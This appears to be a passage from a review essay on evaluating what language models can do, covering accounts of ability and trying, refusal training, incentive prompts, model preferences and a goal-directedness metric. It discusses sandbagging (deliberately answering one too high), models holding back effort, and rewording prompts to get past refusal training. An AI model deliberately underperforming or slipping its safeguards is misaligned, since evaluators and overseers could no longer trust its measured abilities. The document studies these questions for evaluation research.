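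Harding and Sharadin set no percentage for "reliably". They want to exclude a program that picks every token at random, which could print any correct answer by luck but has almost no abilities. They also let the standard depend on the ability, since a developer may worry about a model that produces hate speech even once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a more exact scheme based on the probability that a model solves a given task. Above a threshold δ, which someone still has to choose, the model can solve the task reliably. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible, and tasks in between are uncertain.

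Mandelkern accepts a much lower standard for specific abilities. Suppose a five-year-old hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If she tries at three o'clock and hits it, Mandelkern holds that she was able to hit it at three o'clock. But he agrees that one hit doesn't show a general ability to hit bullseyes. Likewise, one success doesn't show that a model has a general ability to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand runs on average has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand runs.

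### Two-digit addition in three models

Suppose three models learned to add two-digit numbers from the same pretraining. The first is a base model, with no further training. The second has had ordinary instruction training, and the third has had the same instruction training and has also learned to refuse arithmetic.

When the base model gets the text "What is 23 + 34?", it may continue with another question instead of an answer. Changing 23 to 24 doesn't produce an answer one higher, so the output is not an attempt at the sum and the tester discards it. If the prompt starts with a few worked sums, the model completes "23 + 34 =" with 57 and gets nearly all other pairs right too. Harding and Sharadin say that such examples get a model to try. They think a prompt for step-by-step working instead raises the chance of success once the model is trying.

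The instruction-trained model answers the plain question correctly in any reasonable wording, so it counts as able without special prompting. It may have memorised the answers, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model with a memorised table has the ability if the table covers every pair, but not if it has gaps. A table with gaps might still be good enough for a product that only ever receives the sums in it.

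The third model replies, "I can't help with arithmetic." Its reply stays the same when 23 becomes 24, so the tester discards it instead of marking it wrong. A refusal that repeats the numbers, such as "I won't add 23 and 34", changes with them and so can pass the behavioural test. The definition still excludes it, because declining explains the reply better than adding does.

The result depends on how thorough the refusal training was. The model may do the sums if a user presents them as a story about apples. In that case, there are background conditions in which it tries and succeeds, so it can add. If it refuses under every wording, the tester has discarded every response and has no attempts left to score.

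| Model | Score on the plain question | Reliable success under some conditions | Harding and Sharadin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Low | Yes, after worked examples | Able |
| Instruction-trained model | High | Yes | Able |
| Refuses, but answers some wordings | Zero | Yes, with the right wording | Able |
| Refuses every wording | Zero | No | Unclear |

### A model that never tries

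The last row of the table is a version of Lehrer's sweets example. If the conditional covers only the outputs the tester collected, it is trivially true, because none of them is an attempt. By that reasoning, the model can also do every other task it always refuses, including tasks it never learned to do. If the conditional is about what would happen if the model tried, it may well be true for addition, but then a model that will never add two numbers for anyone still counts as able to add.

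Harding and Sharadin illustrate this problem with the example of hate speech. Developers train models on human preferences so that they produce less of it, but Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that the models can still produce it. The training changes the weights relatively little, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour. Users can often get around the training with the right prompt, and further training easily undoes it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, without affecting its success when it does try. They concede that if the training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try, it would seem right to say that the model had lost the ability.

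They reply first that their notion of trying is so thin that the conditional may be neither true nor false in such a case. This avoids the wrong verdict, but the tester still can't say whether the model has the ability. Second, they borrow the 2017 repair and require that some suitable action be practically available to the model. For a model that produces text, they measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as doing the action. If every such output is extremely improbable under every prompt, the action is not available, and the perfectly trained model lacks the ability.

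The second reply is better than the original repair because a tester can estimate a probability without first deciding what the model is able to do, which weakens Kittle's charge of circularity. But it doesn't answer Kittle's other objection, that if the extra condition is a good account of being able to try, it already explains ability and makes the conditional unnecessary. A tester who knows how probable the correct sum is under the best prompt already has most of what the definition was meant to provide, so the clause about trying is useful mainly for excluding coincidences, such as the prompt that dictates 57.

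No tester can run every prompt, so in practice "never tries" means that nobody has yet found a prompt that gets the model to try. When prompting fails, testers can train the model further.

### Whether more training reveals an ability or creates it

If the refusing model adds correctly after fine-tuning, either it could add all along or the fine-tuning taught it to. Harding and Sharadin treat the model before and after fine-tuning as two different models, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights. Strictly, then, success after fine-tuning shows only what the new model can do.

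They still accept it as indirect evidence about the old one. If fine-tuning uses very little computing power compared with the original training, the ability was probably there already. They also suggest using the amount of computing power needed to measure how hard the ability is to bring out. But it is hard to decide how little is little enough, because an ability as narrow as two-digit addition might itself take little training to teach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops formal definitions to distinguish teaching an ability from eliciting it.

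The choice of training examples can also help distinguish refusal from inability. Suppose a tester fine-tunes the refusing model on examples of complying with requests about spelling and geography, and it then starts adding correctly. The examples contained no sums, so they can't have taught it the answers. This would be good evidence that the original model could add and had been refusing. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have become more compliant about spelling and geography but not arithmetic.

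### When the harness counts as part of the model

The narrow boundary around the model also affects the verdict on refusal. Suppose the instruction-trained model runs behind a content filter that blocks every sum before it reaches the user. The user sees exactly what a user of the perfectly trained refuser sees. Harding and Sharadin say that the filtered model keeps its general ability to add but lacks the ability in that deployment. They compare the filter to what philosophers call a *mask*, something that stops a disposition from showing itself. A glass packed in styrofoam, for example, is still fragile even though it won't break when struck. The model and filter together, however, cannot add for any user.

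If the boundary is drawn around the whole system, the system can also be more able than the model inside it. For example, a system whose harness passes sums to a calculator can add even when the model's own arithmetic is poor. The software that completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi raises the same question, on a larger scale, of whether the ability belongs to the model or the system. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the result as a new model when software chains many model calls together in complex ways, but they give no rule for how complex the chaining has to be.

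If fixed features belong to the model, as they suggest, then what counts as the model depends on who is testing it. A company's own testers can switch off its filters and change the hidden instructions. Outside testers who reach the model only through the company's app can't, so for them the filters and instructions are part of the model. The two groups could disagree about whether "the model" can do something and both be right, because they tested different things. To avoid this, a report of an ability has to list what the testers held fixed and what they were free to change.

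The same issue arises when comparing models. HELM, a large evaluation project that began in 2022, gave every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin object that a prompt can suit one model and hamper another, so a fair comparison of abilities should test each model under the conditions where it does best. Choosing prompts this way can reward a tester who finds one that gives the answer away, but the requirement that the model must be trying rules such prompts out. HELM's designers defended their choice on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what ordinary users will get.

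### Mistakes that look like something else

The account also has trouble with some ordinary mistakes, because the more regular a model's errors are, the easier it is to redescribe them as success at a different task. Suppose a model adds each column correctly but forgets to carry, so that it gives 52 for 27 + 35. The explanation that best predicts its answers is that it adds the columns and drops the carry. The account then implies that the model isn't trying to add and that the tester should discard its outputs. But a teacher who saw a child do this would say that the child was trying to add and getting it wrong. If the tester instead discards only the wrong answers, because the right ones also fit ordinary addition, the model will appear to add perfectly.

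A sandbagging model creates the opposite problem. If it deliberately answers one too high, it gives 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however the tester words the question. It passes the behavioural test for trying but gets every sum wrong, so the tester records an inability. The definition can still give the right verdict, because the best explanation may be that the model is aiming at a wrong answer. As with Model D, however, the tester needs evidence beyond the answers to discover that.

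Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to intervene on the model's internal workings. Their definition is also less suited to unwillingness, where a model makes a real attempt but stops early. Under this definition an output either counts as trying or doesn't, so researchers need a separate measure to find out how much of its ability a model uses.

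### Ability without trying

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the definition, but other researchers describe capabilities without mentioning trying. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that talk of capabilities is justified if it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what a model does, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it. On this view, the right answer about the perfect refuser depends on what the person asking needs to predict. A company that plans to publish the weights needs to predict what strangers could get out of the model by retraining it, but a customer who can only use the company's app does not.

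*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. To measure one, a researcher proposes which conditions affect the behaviour, measures those conditions independently, and maps how the probability of the behaviour changes with them. For addition, the conditions might include the number of digits and whether the sum requires carrying. Researchers can then describe the model that forgets to carry by which sums it gets right and which it gets wrong, without deciding what it was trying to do.

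Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, examined theories on which an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying, and found that these theories share some of the conditional analysis's problems. Voudouris and colleagues avoid a direct appeal to trying by distinguishing capabilities from *propensities*, which they also treat as dispositions. The model that refuses sums unless they are about apples could then have a high capability for addition and a low propensity to add when asked directly. But if a model refuses under every condition, its outputs alone can't show whether it lacks the capability or only the propensity.

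## Whether rewards, threats and preferences change a model's performance

In Tolman and Honzik's maze experiment, one meal was enough to show that the rats already knew the route. A similarly effective incentive for language models would help testers interpret failure, because a model that still failed after being offered it would be more likely to lack the ability. Testers can try things that motivate people, such as money, praise and threats, by simply typing them into the prompt. They can also ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then promise it one that it picked.

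A reward promised in a prompt works like food for a hungry rat only if the model does better because of the reward itself. The rat runs for a food pellet but would not run for a pebble. The promise is harder to interpret because it also implies that the answer matters and should be good, and a model might write a better answer because of that implication, whatever the reward was.

### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

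Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if people threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The models answered 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, all multiple-choice. The study compared a plain prompt with eight others. Some promised a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, while others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

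Neither tips nor threats reliably improved performance. On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and most of the differences were small. On the engineering questions, 10 were significant, 9 of them in the Gemini models.

The largest drops came from a threat, written as an email between two people, to shut down and replace the model unless it got the question right in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models did much worse on the engineering questions when the prompt included this email, because they responded to it instead of answering. A tester who added the threat to rule out low motivation would have introduced a new auxiliary factor.

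One prompt did raise Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 percentage points, though no other model gained as much. The prompt told the model it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, and promised a billion dollars for good work. It also said a predecessor had been killed for not checking their work, so the gain may have come from the hint to check rather than the money.

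Meincke and colleagues also found large swings on single questions, up to 36 points better or 35 points worse than with the plain prompt. Chance alone could produce some swings of 36 points among the thousands of comparisons in this study. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 runs has a standard error of about 14 points. So a large swing does not by itself show that a threat brought out knowledge the model otherwise withholds. To find out whether a particular swing was real, a tester would have to run that question again.

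The belief that emotional appeals improve a model's performance goes back to Li, Wang and colleagues (2023). In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, they added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts and reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on one set of tasks and 115 per cent on another. Yet on the first set, the average accuracy of six models rose only from 51.65 to 51.98 per cent across all eleven sentences. It reached 55.24 per cent when they counted only the best-scoring sentences, which they could identify only after seeing the results.

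Emotional prompts have shown little effect on more recent models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put expressions of six emotions in front of questions from six benchmarks and found that accuracy usually stayed close to its normal level. Writing "extremely angry" instead of "angry" made little difference. Results varied more on questions about social situations, where an emotional remark may bear on the answer. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that accuracy changed by at most about 2 per cent and that encouragement produced the largest gain.

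### How models rate their own motivation

A tip might make no difference because the model is already as motivated as it can be, if models can be said to have motivation at all. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, argue that they can, as long as "motivation" refers to patterns of behaviour and implies nothing about experience. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, rate their motivation from 0 to 100 before each of 1,305 tasks, which ranged from planning a holiday to counting to a billion.

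The ratings were consistent when a model rated the same tasks twice, with a correlation of about 0.88 between the two sets. Programming tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive ones low ratings, and the category of a task accounted for 68 per cent of the variation.

In separate sessions, the models carried out the tasks, and GPT-4o scored their answers on seven criteria, such as completeness and attention to detail. The average score correlated with self-rated motivation at 0.33 when the model gave the rating before the task and at 0.41 when it did so afterwards. The ratings therefore account for about 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in scores. The higher correlation is less informative, because a model that rates its motivation afterwards can see its own answer and may be judging how well it did.

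Even the lower correlation does not necessarily mean that motivation improves the work. The set included 169 physical tasks, which a chatbot cannot do, and 70 requests that a model ought to refuse. If a model gives such a task a low rating and then produces a poor answer, inability or refusal could explain both. Nahum and colleagues also had models rate separate aspects of their motivation. Sense of mastery correlated with overall motivation at 0.78, which suggests that the ratings are partly forecasts of success.

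A better test keeps the task the same and tries to change the motivation. Nahum and colleagues put ten passages in front of the tasks. Eight were meant to motivate, for example by promising $1,000, threatening punishment or appealing to a larger purpose. The other two called the task meaningless or futile. The models' ratings moved in the intended direction with both kinds of passage, but their work changed less consistently. Both discouraging passages made answers shorter and worse. The motivating passages helped some models on some measures, and where they helped, they raised the judge's score for effort more than its score for overall performance. The threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it in every model except Llama.

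This asymmetry has two fairly ordinary explanations. A model that already does nearly its best can get much worse but only slightly better. The passage about futility is also close to an instruction not to try hard, so a model trained to follow instructions might write less for that reason alone. In either case, a tester can't use a high rating as evidence that a model is giving its best, because encouragement reliably raised the ratings without reliably improving the answers.

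Some of the ratings probably reflect what people write about such tasks. Nahum and colleagues asked people how motivated a typical human would be to do 60 of the tasks, and their answers correlated with the models' ratings at 0.47. For instance, models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which the people surveyed expected of humans but not of language models.

### Preferences that affect advice more than accuracy

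Money may be the wrong reward. A model might work harder for something it prefers, as Elliott's rats did for bran mash. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined this possibility in five unnamed frontier models. They first asked each model to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and pick the one in each pair with the more positive impact on the world. They also asked it to rank 36 of the recipients in a single list. The two methods produced almost the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

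The researchers then wrote to the models as a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery and was choosing which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice closely matched their earlier preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is unsurprising, because a model that has judged one recipient to do more good will recommend it to a donor, even if the model has no stake in where the money goes.

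Models often declined to choose for the user, and the researchers repeated each request until they got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the choice involved recipients they had ranked low. Three of the models nearly always called the choice a personal decision when they refused to choose for the recipients they ranked highest, but they also appealed to neutrality in more than a quarter of refusals involving those they ranked lowest.

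Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to test whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the prize to a named recipient if the model answered correctly. On a set of 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but the differences were tiny. The model with the clearest pattern was 88.9 per cent accurate for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers. Another model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and this difference was significant on a second, smaller set of questions. Two other models showed no relationship.

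The researchers suppressed refusals in the runs that produced these figures by making the model's reply begin with a statement of compliance. In an early version without this step, models refused so often, and apparently in line with their preferences, that the researchers could not interpret the accuracy figures. A tester who counted those refusals as wrong answers could have concluded that models understand a passage less well when a recipient they dislike would benefit.

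Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect on accuracy is so small. Training that rewards helpfulness may override preferences whenever a user needs help. Or the preferences may be associations picked up from text, consistent enough to produce a ranking but with little influence on anything else. The two explanations have different implications for safety, because if helpfulness training is the reason, preferences might have more effect where that training is weaker.

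BoolQ also gives a model little opportunity to try harder. The prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers had kept reasoning to a minimum. Since a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, trying harder would mostly mean writing more text. The researchers also tried longer tasks involving web searches, programming and hacking puzzles, and again found no significant effect of preference. But they ran these tasks with only ten recipients per model, too few to detect a small difference.

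### Preferred outcomes as incentives for better writing

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used tasks in which extra effort can show in the output. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English.

Each model first made a long series of choices between outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country, or enacting one of two policies. Zhou and Ackerman used these choices to estimate the model's utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks that outcome over others. The utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the choices they had left out of the estimates, so each model's preferences were consistent.

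Each model then wrote two versions of the same piece for a supposed competition. In one prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking if the piece won, and in the other, an outcome from the bottom third. The prompts were otherwise identical, including any suggestion that the work mattered. Three other models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

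Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test three other differences between prompts. In the table, 50 per cent means that neither version was better.

| Difference between the two prompts | Version whose wins count | Average win rate, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard, or none | With the instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
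| "World-class" or "skilled" at the task | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to performance, overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling a model to try hard clearly improved performance in 25 of the 28. Even calling the model a world-class essayist rather than a skilled one improved its essays, although that change offers the model nothing.

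Developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting the harmful outcomes. The models refused some prompts, and Zhou and Ackerman removed those refusals before the comparison. The remaining pieces were still worse than those written with no outcome at stake, especially the grant abstracts, which won only 30 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman compare this to sandbagging, but a drop in quality doesn't show that a model was being strategic. Training to avoid helping with harm might also lead a model to give a weaker answer when it doesn't refuse outright.

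A *ceiling effect*, in which the models already write as well as they can whatever the sponsor promises, doesn't fit the writing results, though a similar effect could explain why tips fail on multiple-choice questions. The models had room to improve, because telling them to try hard produced writing that easily beat writing from the ordinary prompt. When Zhou and Ackerman compared pieces written for preferred outcomes with pieces from that same ordinary prompt, the pieces for preferred outcomes won 48.6 per cent of the time. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

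A larger gap in utility between the paired outcomes did not reliably bring a larger advantage, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the outcomes were too similar in value. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent, but the rates across the other nine tenths rose and fell without a trend. Offers at the top of the scale, such as saving 1,000 lives, led to no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

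Using models as judges is a more serious weakness. In the main comparison, the panel could not pick a winner in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, and the win rates exclude these ties. The judges also tended to prefer longer pieces, and the instruction to try hard made incident reports about 66 words longer, so length may account for some of the instruction's apparent benefit. When Zhou and Ackerman had another model rate specific qualities of the texts and adjusted for length, the instruction still improved qualities such as the depth of argument in essays and the fluency of translations. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this evidence still relies on a model's judgment of good writing.

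This weakness affects the positive results more than the negative one. If models share a bias toward elaborate prose, the judges could overrate pieces written under an instruction to try hard. The same bias could hide a benefit of preferred outcomes only if those outcomes improved the writing in ways the judges missed. The problem is greater in Nahum and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o was the only judge and also one of the models tested.

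### Whether a model believes the offer

The language models in these experiments never received anything they were promised. A model might treat an offer as fiction, particularly if a sponsor promises to save a thousand lives in return for a good essay. If so, a lack of effect would reveal little about how the model would respond to a real offer. Tips have the further problem that a model has no use for money.

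The harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of competition prompt and did change the quality of the writing, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund. But this evidence is indirect. Training to avoid harmful requests may make a model respond to the mention of a weapon, for example, whether or not the weapon is real, while a good outcome might have to be credible to have any effect.

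Slama and colleagues raise a related concern, that models may recognise their prompts as research. Their story of a user in a quiz competition is more ordinary than one about a sponsor who rewards essays by saving lives, but it also had almost no effect on accuracy. A tester could avoid the problem of whether the model believes the prompt by using a real consequence of what the model does. The easiest to arrange is which task the model has to do next.

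### Choosing a task and doing it well

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let 20 models choose between two tasks and then had them work on the one they chose. In one experiment, the two options were the same kind of task, but one was twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically or writing Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues.

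The models usually chose the shorter option more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output. A general habit of saving tokens can't explain this, because it would apply to creative tasks too. The difference between tedious and creative tasks also tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, it correlated with a general index of capability at 0.83. Among the nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

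Wang and colleagues call this *tedium aversion*. A less psychological explanation is that errors build up over a long list, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that picks the shorter list is more likely to get it right. People also complain about sorting long lists, and a model could have learned to choose as they would. Wang and colleagues note that they could not trace which preferences come from pretraining because they lacked models that had only been pretrained.

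In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and nearly always chose abstract, reflective questions similar to what they write when told to write anything. What developers reward doesn't obviously explain many of these choices, since developers want models that do tedious work and give honest answers.

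The choices also appear to depend on a signal inside the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model from Google, that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Its predictions for new tasks correlated at about 0.87 with the measured preferences. The researchers then added the pattern while the model processed one task and subtracted it for the other. Depending on which task received the addition, the model chose a given task about 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

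Prompts can change these preferences a great deal, whereas an experimenter can't change a rat's taste in food by telling it what it likes. When Gilg and colleagues told the model that it adored cheese, it became more likely to choose tasks about cheese. When they had it play an evil character, the internal signal favoured harmful tasks over harmless ones.

All of this concerns which task a model chooses to do. It does not show how well the model does a task that someone else has chosen, as is usual in a test. Nahum and colleagues found that models chose a task 81 per cent of the time on average when it carried a promise of $1,000, up from 50 per cent, but promises of money did not reliably improve their work.

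A model's choices can still affect its score when a test leaves it some freedom over how much to do. Listing every move of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi is tedious, and Model B in effect chose a shorter version when it broke off its list early. Nahum and colleagues suggest that too little effort may explain some of the failures in Apple's study. Wang and colleagues' results make this more plausible, but the models they observed were allowed to choose the shorter task. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model will stop early when the instructions require the whole task.

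### Motivation or cues about the answer

Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation. In their study, the models' ratings, choices and responses to discouragement were related much as they would be in a person. The internal signal that Gilg and colleagues found also supports this conclusion, because it shows that a model's choices depend on something like an evaluation of the options, not only on their wording.

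The other reading is that models follow cues about how good an answer should be. Instruction training teaches a model to produce the kind of text a prompt calls for. A prompt that mentions a world-class essayist calls for a better essay than one that mentions a skilled essayist, and one that describes the task as pointless suggests that a careless answer is acceptable. On this view, a reward improves performance only to the extent that it implies a high standard.

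The cue reading could explain almost any effect of a prompt after the fact. Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison is valuable because the two readings predict different results. Both prompts implied the same standard and differed only in how much the model valued the outcome. If preferences motivated the writing, the model should have written better for the outcome it preferred, but it did not. Two findings from Slama and colleagues also count against motivation by preference. Differences in accuracy were small and inconsistent, and mentioning a donation may have mattered more than who received it. In two of their models, accuracy on the smaller set of questions was higher with any named recipient than with none.

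The cue reading has better support as an explanation of the quality of models' work. Models also have stable preferences that predict which tasks they choose, and calling these a form of motivation is reasonable if the word implies nothing about feelings. The dispute is partly about whether "motivation" means any consistent disposition to choose some tasks over others, which these models have, or requires working harder to get what one prefers, as a rat does for food. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not work harder for what they preferred. The study left out the most capable models because of the cost, and preferences become more consistent as models become more capable, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

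Researchers could test this further with Gilg and colleagues' method by strengthening the internal signal while a model reads about the outcome a sponsor promises, then checking whether its essay improves. If it did, the preference would have affected the quality of the work without any change in the prompt's wording. Until someone finds such an effect, a tester who suspects a model is holding back has more reason to state plainly what a full, careful answer requires than to offer it a reward.

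## Whether models use the abilities they have

Even when a prompt states exactly what a full answer requires, a tester can't tell whether the model did its best without an estimate of what its best would be. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this by testing a model on the separate steps of a task. They calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it carried out each step as well as it did in isolation, then compare this with its actual score.

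They call the result the model's *goal-directedness*, meaning the share of its relevant ability that it applies to the goal in its prompt. AI safety researchers had often used the word for how well a system achieves a goal, which mixes up how able the system is with how much of its ability it uses.

### The formula for goal-directedness

The definition compares three average scores:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

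Here R is the model's actual score, R₀ is the score from choosing every action at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it fully used its ability. E is the average over many runs.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks in a larger set. Picking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model used all its skill at measuring blocks, it would reach 19 cm, but it reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5, so it achieves half of the improvement over chance that its ability allows.

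A model that uses all its ability scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, as it might if it were failing on purpose. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's ability.

The formula compares a model's result with the best that model could do, so a weak model can score 1 on a task it does badly. If another model measures so inaccurately that it could build only a 17 cm tower even using its full skill, the same 17 cm tower gives it a goal-directedness of 1.

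The result is only as accurate as the estimate of full use. If the true figure in the first example were 18 cm, goal-directedness would be 0.67, and if it were 20 cm, it would be 0.4. The formula is least reliable when a model's ability is barely above chance. With a full-use score of 15.2 cm, one extra millimetre of tower height would raise goal-directedness by 0.5.

### The block-stacking tasks

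Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model types a command, for example to measure a block or put it on another, and the software returns the result. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The prompt warns the model about these errors, suggests repeating measurements and sets no limit on how many it can take.

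Repeated measurements matter because many blocks are close in height. If one block is 10 cm tall and another is 9.5 cm, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about 36 per cent of the time. With ten measurements of each, the error rate falls to about 13 per cent.

| Task | What the model has to do | Steps tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
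| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing possible divisions, calculating tower heights, picking the best division |
| Plan and execute | Choose a division and build the towers | The same three steps, plus building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose a division and build the towers | All five steps |

In the two tasks that involve building the equal towers, the software also interfered with the model's work. It had a 20 per cent chance of replacing each of the model's actions with a random one, and a 20 per cent chance of inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage into its reply.

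To estimate how well each model would do on the information-gathering task if it fully used its abilities, the team first asked it to work out the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. A program then took the true heights from the main task, added one of the recorded errors to each, and picked the two blocks that looked tallest. Suppose the true heights are 9.8, 9.2 and 9.0 cm and the program draws errors of +0.1, −0.4 and +0.2. The blocks then appear to be 9.9, 8.8 and 9.2 cm tall, so the program picks the first and third and gets a tower of 18.8 cm, when the best possible is 19 cm. The model's full-use score is the average over 10,000 such simulations.

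The simulations for the other tasks work the same way but include more kinds of error, such as failing to think of a good division. Five blocks can be divided into two towers in only 15 ways, so a model can easily check them all.

### Fewer measurements in a larger task

In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but chance could explain the gap.

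The models' failure to use their abilities was easiest to see when they measured blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again. It then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built towers that were less equal in height than they could have been. Three of its five readings must have been wrong, because they were above 10 cm, the maximum height of a block.

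Taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In a run with four blocks, the same model measured the two that looked tallest four times each and the other two only once, then built the best possible tower. It had no reason to measure the clearly shorter blocks again. The formula allows for this because it uses the height of the tower, not the number of measurements. But most models that measured less in the larger task also chose worse blocks.

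Goal-directedness also differed between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was their only task, but they were no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so their goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the plan-and-execute task, but about as many as expected from their performance on the separate steps.

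The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In another test, the software knocked down a tower once it reached a certain height, and the model could give up or start again. Except among the Gemini models, the more goal-directed models rebuilt more persistently. These results are some evidence of a general disposition, although all the tests involved stacking blocks. The team excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. Most of these were by smaller models, so excluding them could have made those models look more goal-directed than they were.

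### Other explanations for the gap

Large tasks produce long conversations, and models often do worse as a conversation gets longer. To check whether this explained the results on the full task, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation that was at least as long. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions, and the team did not run this check on the OpenAI or Anthropic models.

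The check doesn't rule out another explanation. The experimenters told the model which step to do next, so it didn't have to decide when it had measured enough and should start building. A model that decides this badly may lack a skill that none of the separate steps tests. Part of the gap would then be inability, even though the model could do every step.

The method also assumes that the model understands how the steps fit together. The team read the models' working and found that their general approach was nearly always right. But on the three tasks with two towers, some models needed a reminder that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best, so the prompt told them they would have to consider all the possible divisions. Otherwise, the team could have mistaken a misunderstanding of the problem for a lack of effort.

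A third assumption is that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. If a model also holds back on the separate steps, the tester will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, stopped after three measurements in one run where its only task was to estimate a height. Its answer was off by 2 mm, and more measurements would probably have improved it.

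Everitt and colleagues treat errors on this height-estimation task as evidence of a model's ability, but they also treat the number of measurements it takes as a sign of its persistence. These two uses don't fit together well, because a model that gives up early on the separate task gets a lower estimate of its ability, which makes its goal-directedness on the larger task look higher. A goal-directedness of 1 therefore shows only that the model did as well as its performance on the separate steps predicted. If models do hold back on those steps, the gaps the team found are too small.

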